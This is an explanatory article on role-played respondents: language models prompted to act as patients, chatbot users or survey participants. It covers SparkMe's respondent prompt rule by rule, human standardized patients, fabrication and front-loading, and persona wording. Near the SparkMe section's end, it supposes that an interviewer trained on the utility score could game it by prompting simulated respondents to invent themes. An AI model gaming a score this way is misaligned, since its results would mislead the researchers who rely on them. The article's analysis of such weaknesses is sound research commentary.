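# Persona prompts for role-played respondents: assigning a background, limiting answer length and controlling improvisation

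## What a role-played respondent is and what it is used for

A role-played respondent is a language model prompted to answer questions as a particular person, such as a patient with chest pain, a nurse talking about work, or someone who brings a problem to a chatbot. Researchers use role-played respondents when real people would be too slow, too expensive or at risk of harm. Papers also call them simulated patients, synthetic participants or user simulators, among other names. A user simulator plays the user of another AI system to test or train that system.

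### How a chat model plays a person

The software behind a chatbot is a large language model, a program that generates a likely continuation of a given text. Before each answer the model receives the system prompt (standing instructions that stay in view throughout the conversation), the conversation so far, and the new question. It returns the next answer. The surrounding program then adds question and answer to the conversation, and the cycle repeats. If *s* is the system prompt, *q* a question and *a* an answer, the model draws answer number *t* from the probability distribution P(*a*ₜ | *s*, *q*₁, *a*₁, …, *q*ₜ). A made-up example:

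| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| System prompt | You are Marta, 52, a school-bus driver. Your knee has hurt for three weeks. Answer in one sentence. |
| Question | What brings you in today? |
| Answer | My knee's been killing me, mostly on the stairs. |

The background is the set of facts that the prompt supplies, here Marta's age, job and three weeks of pain. Anything a respondent adds about its character is emergent content, and an addition counts as a fabrication if it states a checkable fact that the background neither states nor implies. The stairs are not in the background, so they are a fabrication, though a plausible one. They are also now part of the character, because the model will receive the sentence about them again with every later question. The model has no other record of Marta, so a detail that appears in neither the prompt nor the transcript does not exist until someone asks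 about it.

When the respondent plays a chatbot user, a model trained to write the chatbot's half of a conversation has to write the person's half. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) handles this by swapping the role labels, so that the respondent receives the tested chatbot's messages as user messages. A simulated user also has duties that an interviewee does not, which *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) lists as opening the conversation based on a goal, following up on the replies, and ending the conversation once it has run its course.

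### Testing the questioner, or predicting the public

One purpose of a role-played respondent is to test the person or AI asking the questions. Because the designer wrote the respondent's background, they know what there was to find and can score the questioner on how much of it they uncovered. Anugraha, Padmakumar and Yang (2026), in *SparkMe*, tested an AI interviewer on simulated interviewees before trying it on 70 real ones. Du, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can Simulate Standardized Patients via Agent Coevolution*, used medical records to build simulated patients for trainee doctors to question.

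Role-played respondents can also be used to test a chatbot's safety. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests how chatbots respond to users who may be suicidal. Clinicians set the risk levels of 100 personas in advance: 30 high, 30 medium, 30 low, and 10 with no risk as a control group. Asking people to act out these conversations would raise ethical questions and not scale.

A known background also makes controlled experiments possible. Aquilina and colleagues ran each of their 30 personas in two versions, one distressed and the other equally distressed but also holding a delusional belief, such as that the chatbot is conscious. The two versions otherwise match, which would be impossible with a real patient, so differences in the chatbots' replies point to the delusion as the cause. Across six chatbots and 4,200 conversations, the delusional framing cut the rate of safety interventions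 by a factor of up to 4.5.

The other purpose is to predict what real people would say. In a synthetic survey, a researcher gives a model many profiles, asks each the same question, and treats the spread of answers as an estimate of public opinion. Naous and colleagues cite earlier work that uses language models to estimate survey responses, and suggest that models trained on users' own writing could also supply free-text answers. The designer knows the profile but not the right answer, so the prediction can only be checked against answers from real people.

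Developers often use these tests to predict how a product will do with the public. Naous and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o help simulated users with programming and mathematics tasks. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user, and 57.4% when the user was UserLM-8b, a small model they had trained on real users' messages. They consider the lower figure more realistic, and they may well be right, but some of the drop may come from a harder task rather than a more lifelike user. UserLM-8b added demands that were missing from the assigned task, such as a particular function name, at a rate of 43.8% on their measure, against 1.1% for GPT-4o.

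Whether such additions are a fault depends on the purpose. In a test, they make scoring unreliable. If Marta tells one trainee about the stairs and another that her knee locks, the two trainees are examining different patients, and either can earn credit for "discovering" a detail that was made up during the interview. Some additions are harmless. The human role-players interviewed for *Capturing and cultivating the simulated patient/participant (SP) experience* saw no problem in making up a pet's name, but were wary of revealing anything that might lead learners in a different direction.

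When a role-played respondent is used to predict what people would say, nearly every useful answer goes beyond the background. If the profile already included the person's view of a new tax, there would be no point in asking about it. Invented answers are a problem when they differ from those of the people the respondent represents, for example by being too moderate or too much like every other respondent's. Adding more respondents averages out one odd detail but doesn't remove a bias they all share. A closed-world rule, which tells the model to use only its background and otherwise say "I don't know", can protect a test but would leave a survey almost blank.

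### The human forerunner

Medical schools faced the same design problem decades earlier. A standardized patient is someone a school trains to portray a patient in a realistic and repeatable way. The neurologist Howard Barrows introduced the first at the University of Southern California in 1963. UMass Chan Medical School's *Dr. Howard Barrows, MD Introduces World's 1st Standardized Patient* traces the idea partly to a conversation he had with a real patient after a neurology board examination. The patient told Barrows that he had got back at a hostile examinee by switching an abnormal reflex from one foot to the other. Barrows reasoned that if a patient could fake a finding at will, a healthy person could learn to do so.

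The first character was "Patty Dugger", a paraplegic woman with multiple sclerosis, modelled on a patient at the Los Angeles County Hospital. Barrows coached Rose McWilliams to show the paralysis, the reflexes, the loss of sensation and the blindness in one eye, along with the real patient's anxiety. After each encounter, McWilliams recorded on a checklist what the student had done. One comment on the debut was "Hollywood Invades USC Medical School", and other medical schools complained to the dean.

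Barrows called these actors "programmed patients". According to *The Evolution From Standardized to Virtual Patients in Medical Education* (Hamilton, Molzahn and McLemore, 2024), the psychometrician Geoff Norman later named them "standardized patients" to stress that the clinical problem would not vary from student to student. This consistency mattered most in examinations, where candidates rotate through stations with a different patient at each. Of 195 medical schools in the United States, 187 now advertise their use of standardized patients.

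The actor works from a case script. In *Comparing the Quality of Direct-to-Consumer Telemedicine*, a study that sent standardized patients to online doctors in China, the script had a detailed background story, an opening statement, and an illness history in question-and-answer form, meant to cover every question a doctor might ask. No script can cover every question, so for *Comparing the Quality of Primary Care between Public and Private Providers*, trainers also taught their actors principles and excuses for questions outside the script. According to Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017), in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, high-stakes examinations call for highly repeatable behaviour so that every candidate gets a fair chance, while in ordinary teaching a well-trained actor can respond more freely.

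Scripts also separate what the actor volunteers from what the candidate has to ask for, and even trained actors find it hard to hold back the latter. In *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (Baig, Beran and colleagues, 2014), physicians reviewed recordings of a licensing-related examination for foreign-trained doctors in Alberta. In a chest-pain case, the actors gave history without being asked in one of 24 encounters. In an ectopic pregnancy case, the physicians marked the actresses as volunteering their gynaecological history in 20 of 36 encounters, and the rate varied widely between actresses with the same script. Front-loading, the habit of revealing most of the background in the first answers, therefore occurred in human role-play before language models existed.

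Educators have begun to give the same material to software. In *Application of AI-based virtual standardized patients in physician-patient communication training*, researchers wrote one set of case scripts and used it both to train human actors and to prompt a chat model.

### An assistant in the respondent's chair

A respondent's prompt, like an actor's case script, has to specify the respondent's background, how much to reveal in one answer, and what the respondent may improvise when a question goes beyond that background. But an actor is already a person, while a chat model is an assistant that its developers have trained to be helpful, complete and polite. Interviewees often answer only half the question, misremember, or lose patience and leave.

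Naous and colleagues measured how much chat models' training as assistants still affects their behavior when they play users. Their prompts told the models to behave like users, spread information over several messages, avoid wordiness and make the occasional typo. In one test, the simulated user had asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replied that it did not know and asked the user for the answer. Someone who needed help would not have an answer, but GPT-4o, the stronger assistant, gave one in about 61% of cases, compared with about 20% for the smaller GPT-4o mini.

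Those models date from 2024, but newer ones show the same tendency. In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models at each turn of 735 real eight-turn conversations whether the user would now give up. GPT 5.4 picked the right turn in 3.9% of the conversations and Gemini 3 Flash in 10.7%. Choosing one of the eight turns at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

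Jeong and colleagues also looked for the conflict inside a model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had it reflect on the same dialogues once from the user's side and once from the assistant's, recorded its activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text), and took the average difference as a "user direction". This direction was modestly opposed to most of the assistant-like traits they compared it with, most strongly to being accommodating, rational and cooperative. Pushing the activations along it immediately changed the model's style. Given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, the unaltered model wrote a request that covered the manual, the parts, the tools and the need for a secure result. The altered model wrote two short sentences saying it needed help and asking for guidance. Stronger pushes, however, made the individual profiles in the prompt less distinct, so the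 model could sound like a user without sounding like the particular person described.

Medical roles add a difficulty because the model knows a great deal of medicine but must play a patient who does not, while holding back information the doctor is supposed to elicit. Du and colleagues consider prompting alone inadequate for this. They scored systems from 0 to 1, with higher scores for patients that seldom gave away the diagnosis or too much detail at once. A model with a step-by-step reasoning prompt scored 0.67, and their own system, which retrieves good earlier answers as examples, scored 0.94.

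Prompts can correct some of this. Belli and colleagues' first simulated users wrote several grammatically perfect paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. After the team added instructions on style and on when to break off, messages became shorter and many users left, apparently frustrated. Other habits were harder to correct. Aquilina and colleagues found that when the chatbot gave a harmful reply, the commercial models they tried often dropped the role and flagged the content, so they used an open-weight model instead.

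The main alternative to prompting is to train a model on real users' messages, as Naous and colleagues did. Such simulators often behave more like humans but, according to *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), are harder to adapt to a new profile, which is a serious drawback for anyone who needs to simulate one specific person. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) notes that prompted role-play remains the usual choice when developers train assistants on simulated conversations, despite growing evidence that it represents human users poorly.

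### Three measures

Evaluations of respondents produce thousands of transcripts, more than people can read, so most researchers use an LLM judge, a language model that scores each transcript against a written rubric. Belli and colleagues' judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. Its chance-corrected agreement with clinicians was at least 0.77, about the same as agreement between clinicians.

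Krippendorff's alpha is a common measure of such agreement. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers want at least 0.8 and distrust anything below about 0.67. Agreement can vary greatly with what is being judged. Aquilina and colleagues report agreement coefficients, also written α, of 0.72 to 0.82 between people and their LLM judge on safety, but only 0.31 to 0.55 on empathy, where the human raters did not agree well among themselves either.

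Pearson's correlation (*r*) measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation. In 3,150 simulated conversations, Jeong and colleagues found an *r* of 0.426 between activation along the user direction and similarity to real users. Squaring *r* gives the share of variation the two have in common, which is about 18% here. Correlation does not depend on absolute level, so a respondent whose answers were always exactly three times as long as the humans' would still correlate perfectly with them on length.

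## A complete respondent prompt, rule by rule

SparkMe is an AI interviewer, built at Stanford University, that asks workers how AI is changing their jobs. Anugraha and colleagues released it in February 2026 and tested it on 200 role-played respondents, whose prompt appears in an appendix to their paper. The prompt has five blocks, in order: context, background, chat history, instructions and output format. The paper doesn't explain the individual rules, so the habits they seem meant to counter are inferred here from their wording.

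### The blocks around the rules

The context block tells the model to play a real person in an interview and to reply naturally, in a way that fits the character's personality and background. Without it, a chat model would answer as an assistant. On the first turn, the respondent may only say that it is happy to start. Otherwise, a model that has just received a long biography and no question would probably introduce itself by reciting the biography.

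The background block holds the profile, with a few notes under each heading from the interviewer's topic guide. In the excerpt that Anugraha and colleagues print from a production clerk's profile, the education heading has four notes: an associate degree from a community college, a field related to industrial technology or manufacturing, coursework in subjects such as blueprint reading, and lab work on computer-controlled machine tools. This layout makes scoring easy. It may also encourage front-loading, because a question about education matches all four notes and the model has to leave out three of them.

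The chat history consists of the transcript so far, with the respondent's lines labelled, and an instruction to answer the interviewer's last question. Because the transcript is ordinary text in the prompt, the model does not receive the respondent's earlier answers as assistant messages. This avoids the problem that Aquilina and colleagues solved by swapping role labels.

The instructions come after the transcript, so they stay close to the point where the model starts writing, even late in a long interview. The output format comes next and requires the model to reply directly as the user, with no tags, reasoning or preamble. Chat models often open with a line such as "Here is how a production clerk might answer", which an interviewer would have to treat as part of the answer.

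### The instructions

Under the general rules, the respondent must answer every question and let the interviewer set the depth and direction. It must not anticipate follow-up questions. Doing so saves time for an assistant's user, but in an interview it gives away material the interviewer is supposed to ask for.

The ban on skipping is probably meant to prevent refusals and evasions, but the prompt has no rule for questions that the profile doesn't cover. If the interviewer asks how many people work at the clerk's company and the profile has no figure, the respondent can't skip the question, and the prompt never offers "I don't know" as an answer, so the easiest way to comply is to make up a number.

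The next rule is the "human stopping heuristic": "Humans stop talking once they have given a sufficient answer, not a complete one." Chat models tend to give the complete answer. Unlike a word limit, the heuristic gives the model a principle for deciding where to stop. The respondent should aim for the first reasonable stopping point, assume that the interviewer may interrupt, and not try to close the topic itself.

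Two numerical limits reinforce this. An answer should have one or two sentences and typically reveal about one concrete fact. The sentence limit counters answers that run to several paragraphs, but a model can still string five facts together with commas in one sentence. The fact limit rules this out, as does a further rule against compressing several ideas, timelines or facts into one answer. The fact limit is harder to apply, because "I coordinate production schedules and expedite materials" could count as one fact about a job or as two.

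One rule deals with vague questions such as "Tell me about your work". A chat model tends to answer these by addressing every possible reading. The respondent must briefly note the ambiguity, then either ask a short clarifying question or state one assumption and answer on that basis, but not both. The rule penalises interviewers that open with broad questions, which seems fair in a test of interviewers, although many real people would just start talking.

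Under the content guidelines, the respondent should not stray into other periods, jobs or institutions unless asked, repeat earlier answers, or produce lists. It should also avoid commenting on its own motivation, passion or energy, presumably because models playing professionals readily claim to be passionate about their work. That last rule fits the study badly because the topic guide includes workers' motivations for learning new technology and the tasks they most enjoy, so the respondent has to discuss its motivation to answer some questions.

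The earlier rules all restrict the respondent, but the section on emergence encourages interpretations, opinions, personal insights and "non-obvious takeaways" that the background does not contain. This rule seems designed to keep the model from merely reciting its notes. The emergent content must be "reflective, not biographical", so the prompt bars new life events, credentials, dates and timeline facts. This counters models' tendency to support claims with made-up anecdotes. The bar has an exception, introduced by "unless", but its wording is unclear. If a direct question is enough to trigger it, as with the rule on straying into other periods and jobs, an interviewer can get the model to invent biographical details by asking for them.

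Letting respondents invent reflections but not biography would protect a medical case, which rests on facts, better than it protects SparkMe's interviews, which are largely about attitudes to AI. A respondent can make up a view on whether AI will replace its job without breaking any rule, and that view then becomes part of the data.

Each answer may contain at most one such insight. The limit counters the habit of drawing several lessons from every small event. The prompt also includes a preferred pattern, which is to make one point anchored in the profile, optionally add one insight, and then stop.

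The style rules specify a natural, conversational and confident tone, like that of "a strong candidate who knows when to stop talking". This wording suits a job interview and should prevent stiff or essay-like prose. But all 200 respondents received the same rules, so they talk in much the same way despite knowing different things. No respondent has instructions to ramble, hesitate or lose interest.

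The final rule, marked "absolute", forbids summaries and closing remarks such as "happy to elaborate". Such offers are the assistant's customer-service sign-off. In an interview, they sound wrong and also reveal that there is more to find. This is the third instruction to stop, after the heuristic and the preferred pattern. The repetition suggests that one instruction was not enough, though the paper does not describe earlier drafts.

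### One question, three answers

An invented example shows how the rules work together.

| Text | Content |
|---|---|
| Background | Tomas, 41, dispatcher at a bakery for nine years. Plans the delivery routes each morning in a spreadsheet. Has a chatbot write apologies to shops when a delivery is late. Does not let it plan routes, because it doesn't know which streets close on market days. |
| Question | What do you use AI for at work? |
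| Answer that obeys the prompt | Mostly I have it write the apology when a delivery's late. It's better at sounding sorry than I am. |
| Answer that is too long | I've been a dispatcher here for nine years, and I plan all the routes each morning in a spreadsheet. I use a chatbot to write apologies to shops when deliveries are late, but I don't let it plan routes because it doesn't know which streets close on market days. Happy to go into more detail on any of that! |
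| Answer that invents biography | It writes my apologies when a delivery's late. I started using it after we lost a hotel contract over a rude email. |

The first answer gives one fact from the profile and one reflection, and leaves the routes for a later question. The long answer contains nothing false, but it leaves the interviewer almost nothing to discover, so a poor interviewer would score as well as a good one. The invented answer is the hardest to catch because it is as short as the first and sounds at least as human, so a reader who checked only length and tone would pass it. It also makes the interviewer likely to ask about the hotel.

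### The experiment

Anugraha and colleagues built the 200 profiles from responses to an existing survey of workers. The topic guide has 10 topics and 48 subtopics, from education and job title to trust in AI and fears about job security. According to their code repository, one script generates facts for each subtopic from a worker's survey record, and another turns those facts into the profile given to the respondent. The profiles therefore elaborate on real workers' answers.

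SparkMe divides the interviewer's work among three agents. One asks the questions, a second keeps notes and tracks which subtopics are done, and a third plans ahead. Every two turns, the planner simulates three possible continuations of the interview, each three turns long, and favours the most promising. In the main experiment, Alibaba's Qwen3-30B powered both the interviewer and the respondent.

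The SparkMe paper compares its interviewer with four earlier ones. Interview-GPT is a single model with guidelines from interviewing research in its prompt. LLM-Roleplay, also a single model, works through the subtopics in a fixed order and tries each up to three times. MimiTalk adds a supervisor that advises the interviewer, and StorySage is a team of agents designed for biographical interviews. Interview-GPT, MimiTalk and StorySage had no stopping rule, so the study capped them at 72 questions.

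An LLM judge scored coverage by comparing the interviewer's notes with the facts in the profile. For each subtopic it gave a score from 1 (no facts present) to 5 (every fact explicitly present), which the authors rescaled to run from 0 to 1. They then combined coverage with two other quantities into a measure they call utility. With their weights it is

U = *C*/48 − *L*/72 + *E*/24,

where *C* is the sum of the coverage scores for the 48 planned subtopics, *L* is the number of questions after the first ten, and *E* is the corresponding sum for emergent subtopics, meaning relevant themes that the guide does not include. A fully covered emergent subtopic is worth twice as much as a planned one and pays for three extra questions.

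| Interviewer | Coverage, Qwen3-30B | Peak utility, Qwen3-30B | Coverage, GPT-4.1-mini | Peak utility, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparkMe | 0.977 | 1.017 | 0.977 | 0.943 |
| Interview-GPT | 0.930 | 0.807 | 0.995 | 0.744 |
| MimiTalk | 0.903 | 0.882 | 0.992 | 0.870 |
| LLM-Roleplay | 0.894 | 0.636 | 0.988 | 0.630 |
| StorySage | 0.643 | 0.656 | 0.918 | 0.806 |

With Qwen3-30B, SparkMe reached its coverage of 0.977 within 38 turns. When OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini played both sides instead, SparkMe still led in utility but had lower coverage than three of its four rivals and needed up to 53 turns. The paper concludes that anyone adopting such a system should choose the interviewer's model to suit the setting.

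They also kept Qwen3-30B as the interviewer and changed only the respondent's model. With OpenAI's larger GPT-OSS-120B, SparkMe reached a similar utility in fewer turns. With OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-3-27B, which they describe as weaker, coverage and utility ended slightly lower. These trials show that SparkMe's results do not depend on one respondent model. But they tested only SparkMe, so they don't show whether the rival systems would have ranked the same with other respondents.

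The experiments varied the models, the planning weights and how far the planner looked ahead, but every respondent received the same rules. The results therefore don't show what the stopping heuristic, the fact limit or any other rule contributes.

This gap also affects the comparison between interviewers, because short answers disadvantage some interviewers more than others. Interview-GPT is instructed to ask follow-up questions whenever answers are very short, and LLM-Roleplay is instructed to ask again when an answer lacks details such as dates, tools or figures. Respondents limited to two sentences and one fact will repeatedly trigger both instructions. Each extra question lowers utility, so more talkative respondents might have produced a different ranking.

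### Credit for what the respondent adds

In the body of the paper, Anugraha and colleagues describe respondents that answer "using only the information provided in their profile", which would be a closed-world rule or close to one. The prompt contains no such rule, and its section on emergence encourages respondents to go beyond the profile.

The conflict matters because the interviewers earn credit for emergent subtopics. The scripts generate profile facts subtopic by subtopic, so nearly everything in a profile already belongs to a planned subtopic. The judge accepts a theme as emergent only if no planned subtopic could reasonably contain it. Most of the credited themes therefore seem to have come from outside the profiles, and respondents who had used only their profiles would probably have given the interviewers almost nothing emergent to find.

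SparkMe needed this credit for emergent subtopics to reach a utility score of 1.017, because coverage can add at most 1 and questions can only reduce the score. Without the planner, SparkMe covered fewer of these subtopics and its utility fell.

The measure has a reasonable defence. All five interviewers questioned the same kind of respondent, given the same encouragement to offer insights, and the other four covered no emergent subtopics, so SparkMe's questions must have drawn out something that theirs did not. But drawing a new theme out of a language model is easier to interpret as skill if the theme existed before the question was asked.

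In one of the paper's examples, a respondent wanted a tool that would check engineering designs against current American and European aviation rules. When SparkMe probed further, the respondent explained that a missed European update had recently delayed a project. The wish for a tool is an opinion, which the prompt allows, but the delay is a life event. If the delay was in the respondent's profile, SparkMe uncovered it, as a good interviewer should. If not, the respondent made it up under questioning, and the authors present the result as a success. Only that respondent's profile could show which happened, and the paper excerpts only the production clerk's.

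A printed exchange with a simulated lawyer raises the same doubt. SparkMe asked whether the lawyer had ever found a tool worth using despite its poor integration with other software. The respondent recalled one that mapped legal arguments. It said it had used the tool on a complex motion to dismiss, exported the output to a whiteboard and checked every cited case by hand. It added that the tool had exposed a structural flaw in its argument. The answer has three sentences and several facts, so it breaks both length limits whether or not the story was in the profile.

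In the same exchange, SparkMe suggested that AI might serve as a "stress test" for the lawyer's reasoning, and the respondent then described using it that way, in the same words. The prompt has no rule against agreeing too readily, although it does have rules against talking too much.

### How many facts fit into 38 answers?

The coverage score can serve as a rough check on whether respondents obeyed the limit of about one fact per answer. The paper does not include this calculation, which is inferred from its figures. The clerk's profile excerpt shows two subtopics with four notes each. If the other subtopics are similar, a profile's 48 subtopics hold about 192 facts. Coverage of 0.977 then means that a respondent revealed roughly 188 facts in 38 answers, or about five per answer. At one fact per answer, it would have revealed only about a fifth of its profile.

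Shorter profiles would reduce the number, but even with one fact per subtopic, the respondents would have had to reveal about 47 facts in 37 answers, since the first answer is only a greeting. Facts that count towards several subtopics would also help. For example, a job title also gives some information about seniority and daily tasks.

The figures for MimiTalk are stranger. It covered no emergent subtopics, so its peak utility of 0.882 must be coverage minus the penalty for questions. Coverage cannot exceed 1, so the peak must have come at most eight questions after the ten that carry no penalty. By question 18, MimiTalk's notes must therefore have matched at least 88% of the profile. At four facts per subtopic, that is more than nine facts per answer, which is hard to imagine in two sentences. The published averages may not fit together exactly, though, because the same arithmetic fails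 for StorySage, whose peak utility is higher than its final coverage.

A lenient judge could explain much of this. For an average of 0.977, at least 88% of subtopics must have received the top score, which the rubric reserves for notes that state every fact explicitly. Anugraha and colleagues compared the judge, again Qwen3-30B, with three human raters on 100 sets of notes. It gave the same score as the humans in 41.9% of cases, came within one point in 74.2%, and was off by three points or more on a five-point scale in about one case in eight. Kendall's τ, which measures how consistently two raters rank items and runs from −1 to 1, was 0.52. The humans also had trouble agreeing with each other (Krippendorff's α = 0.65). Anugraha and colleagues do not report whether the judge tended to score too high or too low, so the effect of leniency on the average can't be calculated.

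So either the respondents often exceeded the fact limit, or the judge scored coverage too generously, or the typical profile contains far fewer facts than the excerpt. Counting the facts in a few dozen transcripts would show which. Until then, the high coverage is poor evidence that the brevity rules worked.

### Seventy real workers

The authors acknowledge that simulated respondents may answer differently from people and cannot capture the full diversity of human behaviour, but defend them as a controlled, repeatable way to compare systems. They followed the simulations with a study of 70 real workers from seven professions. Half talked to SparkMe and half to MimiTalk, the strongest rival in the simulations, for up to 45 minutes by text or voice.

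The workers rated SparkMe higher on a five-point scale for coverage (4.37 against 3.14), depth (4.06 against 3.09), accuracy (4.23 against 3.46) and adapting to their answers (4.09 against 3.49). All four differences were statistically significant. The two systems scored about the same for clarity and comfort. Five experts in qualitative or human-centred research also read 20 transcripts without knowing which system had conducted each interview. They rated SparkMe higher for probing (3.85 against 2.70) and for responding to what people said (4.00 against 2.95). MimiTalk scored slightly higher for not putting words in people's mouths (4.20 against 3.75), but that difference could be due to chance.

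In the study with real workers, whose lives extend beyond any topic guide, SparkMe also drew out new themes, while the paper's procedure found none in the MimiTalk interviews. Other workers in the same professions rated SparkMe's themes as highly relevant (4.14) and moderately new (3.34). SparkMe's advantage over MimiTalk therefore does not come only from role-played respondents making things up.

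It provides much less evidence about the respondent prompt. Both the simulations and the workers put SparkMe ahead of MimiTalk, but that is only one of the ten possible pairs among the five interviewers, and no human interviewers took part. The paper does not compare the workers' answers with the simulated ones for length or for how much was volunteered. Coverage could not be scored in the same way either, because there was no list of facts to check a real worker's answers against. The workers judged coverage themselves, using summaries of their own interviews.

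Anugraha and colleagues suggest that, as simulated users improve, developers could use the utility score to train interviewers automatically, and they call the quality of simulated users the current bottleneck. With the present prompt, an interviewer trained this way could raise its score by learning which questions make the simulated respondent invent themes, because each new theme is worth three extra questions whether it comes from the respondent's profile or is made up.

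## Writing the background

The less a background contains, the more the respondent has to make up. SparkMe uses lists of notes as backgrounds. A designer can also describe a person with a few demographic labels, a life story, the transcript of a real interview, or a store of memories that a program searches at each question. The format affects which details are missing, and a language model fills them in with whatever it associates with the kind of person described so far.

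### Five descriptions of one person

The table describes Marta, the school-bus driver with the sore knee, in each form. She is invented, so her transcript only stands in for a real one.

| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Demographic labels | You are a 52-year-old white woman who drives a school bus. |
| Fact list | Age: 52. Job: school-bus driver, 11 years. Lives with: her father, 81. Knee: painful for three weeks. Last check-up: six years ago. |
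| Life story | I took the bus job when the cannery closed, because it came with health insurance. My father moved in after his fall, so my evenings are his. |
| Interview transcript | Interviewer: How do you feel about doctors? Marta: They're fine. Dad's is fine. It's just, you wait two hours and then he looks at the screen. |
| Memory bank | March: cancelled my check-up, Dad had fallen. May: knee hurt getting down from the bus. (A program adds the entries closest to each question to the prompt.) |

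If the background contains only labels, the model has to supply nearly everything else. When a trainee asks whether Marta trusts doctors, the model can only use what it has learned about white women in their fifties who drive buses, so its answer is mostly stereotype.

A fact list settles the details it covers, but the model still supplies motives, feelings and the connections between facts, and stereotypes enter through these additions. The choice of headings matters too. If the list covers income and religion but not temperament, the model has to guess Marta's temperament from her income and religion.

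A life story gives the respondent motives and a voice, which the model then has to extend to subjects the story doesn't cover. It matters a lot who wrote the story. If a model wrote it from demographic labels, the story already contains the stereotypes attached to those labels, and they now look like facts about the respondent.

A transcript of a real interview gives the model the person's own words, including their contradictions, so the model has to guess only about subjects that the interviewer never raised or the person avoided. Those guesses can still follow stereotypes.

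A memory bank can hold far more than a prompt, but the model receives only what the search returns, so it can lack a detail that the bank contains. For example, a question about insurance might not bring up the cancelled check-up, and the model would then guess. None of the studies below tests a memory bank on its own, so the evidence concerns the other four forms.

### Wording the labels

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers that simulate people with language models and found that their prompts differ mainly in how they assign the role and how they signal the group. Prompts assign the role directly ("You are a Hispanic woman"), in the third person ("Think of a Hispanic woman"), or through a short scripted interview that presents the same labels as the persona's answers to questions about its gender and ethnicity. They signal the group in ordinary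 words, as a category with a value ("a person of gender 'female'"), or only through a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia". Thirty papers assigned the role directly, and only four used the interview format.

Lutz and colleagues tested all nine combinations of the three role formats and three signals on five open-weight models, for 15 groups (five ethnicities by three genders). In the open tasks, the models wrote a self-description or a social media bio, 100 times per prompt. In the closed task, they answered 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys as members of the eight groups that the survey data covered.

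For the open tasks, the analysis assumes that race and gender alone should not determine how people describe themselves. It counts "marked words", which appear significantly more often for one group than for a reference group. The lists read like caricatures: "resilience" and "strength" for Black women, "faith" and "hospitality" for Middle Eastern men, "beer" and "computer" for white men.

Surnames and the interview format produced the fewest marked words in all five models. They also narrowed the differences between groups, measured by the standard deviation of the marked-word count. For self-descriptions with directly assigned, plainly worded labels, the study's regression predicts a standard deviation of 14.3 words in Llama-3.3-70B. The interview format lowers this by 5.3 words and surnames by 5.9. Across the five models, the estimated reduction is 37% to 40% for the interview format and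 41% to 57% for surnames. Switching to the third person made no significant difference.

Some models also changed language. When OLMo-2-32B was told directly and in plain words that it was Hispanic, it wrote 72% of its self-descriptions in a language other than English, although every prompt was in English. It wrote all of them in English in the interview format. But the smallest Llama model switched languages a little more often in the interview format (12.6% against 8.3%).

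For the survey questions, Lutz and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much of one distribution of answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to match another. A distance of zero means the two are identical. In OLMo-2-7B, the best model on this task, the interview format reduced the distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt named the group outright. Random answers scored 0.25. With surnames, the distance stayed at 0.14 in all three role formats. Surnames may reduce stereotypes because they give the model less information about the person, which doesn't help it predict a group's opinions.

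The interview format generally made models drop the role more often, and for some groups Gemma-3-27B did so in every response. Lutz and colleagues removed those responses before they counted marked words, so the format's good scores come only from answers that stayed in character. They put the persona in the user's message, as most earlier studies had. They expect a system prompt to cause fewer lapses but did not test one. Surnames can also suggest an unintended background. One model turned "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name chosen to signal a Black American, into a history enthusiast from Paris.

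### Do labels help at all?

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compared two chat models' answers to 31 World Values Survey questions with and without a description of a respondent. Each description gave up to eight facts about an American who had taken the survey: gender, age, education, employment, occupation, income, religion and ethnicity.

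Llama-2-13B picked the respondent's real answer 36.6% of the time with the labels and 37.0% without them. Qwen3-4B did so 39.8% of the time with them and 39.1% without. Random guessing would score 27.3%. Neither difference between having and not having the labels was statistically significant, although the abstract reports significantly worse performance "in many cases".

The effect of labels varied somewhat between groups, which the averages don't show. With labels, Llama's accuracy rose from 32.9% to 36.2% for the 45 respondents with the least education and fell from 38.4% to 37.5% for the 1,148 with the most. The largest shifts came in the smallest groups, where chance has the most influence. Because the study compares all eight attributes with none, it can't show whether the first three help and the next five do harm.

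Both models are small, and Llama-2 dates from 2023, but a much stronger model gained almost as little from labels. The current version of *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used Claude Opus 5.5. Given a real person's demographics, the model matched 60.4% of that person's survey answers. Always choosing the most common answer in the sample would have matched 59.3%.

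Labels do somewhat better in experiments. Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *HumanStudy-Bench*, rebuilt 12 classic studies of human behaviour, on subjects such as framing, trust and the sharing of money, and ran them on ten models with four kinds of background. Their main score estimates the probability that the simulated and human data support the same conclusion. If π_h is the probability that an effect exists given the human data, and π_a is the probability given the simulated data, the basic form of the score is

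*A* = π_h π_a + (1 − π_h)(1 − π_a).

The human evidence for these classic effects is strong, so π_h is usually close to 1 and the score is close to π_a. The averages below use the published scores of the ten models.

| Background | Mean score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.382 |
| "You are a human participant" | 0.373 |
| The same, with age, gender and education | 0.415 |
| Life story | 0.418 |

Nine of the ten models scored higher with demographics than with no background, though the difference only just reached significance (p = 0.049). The life story added no reliable improvement (p = 0.82). It raised the scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3 Next by more than 0.05 and lowered those of Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast by about as much.

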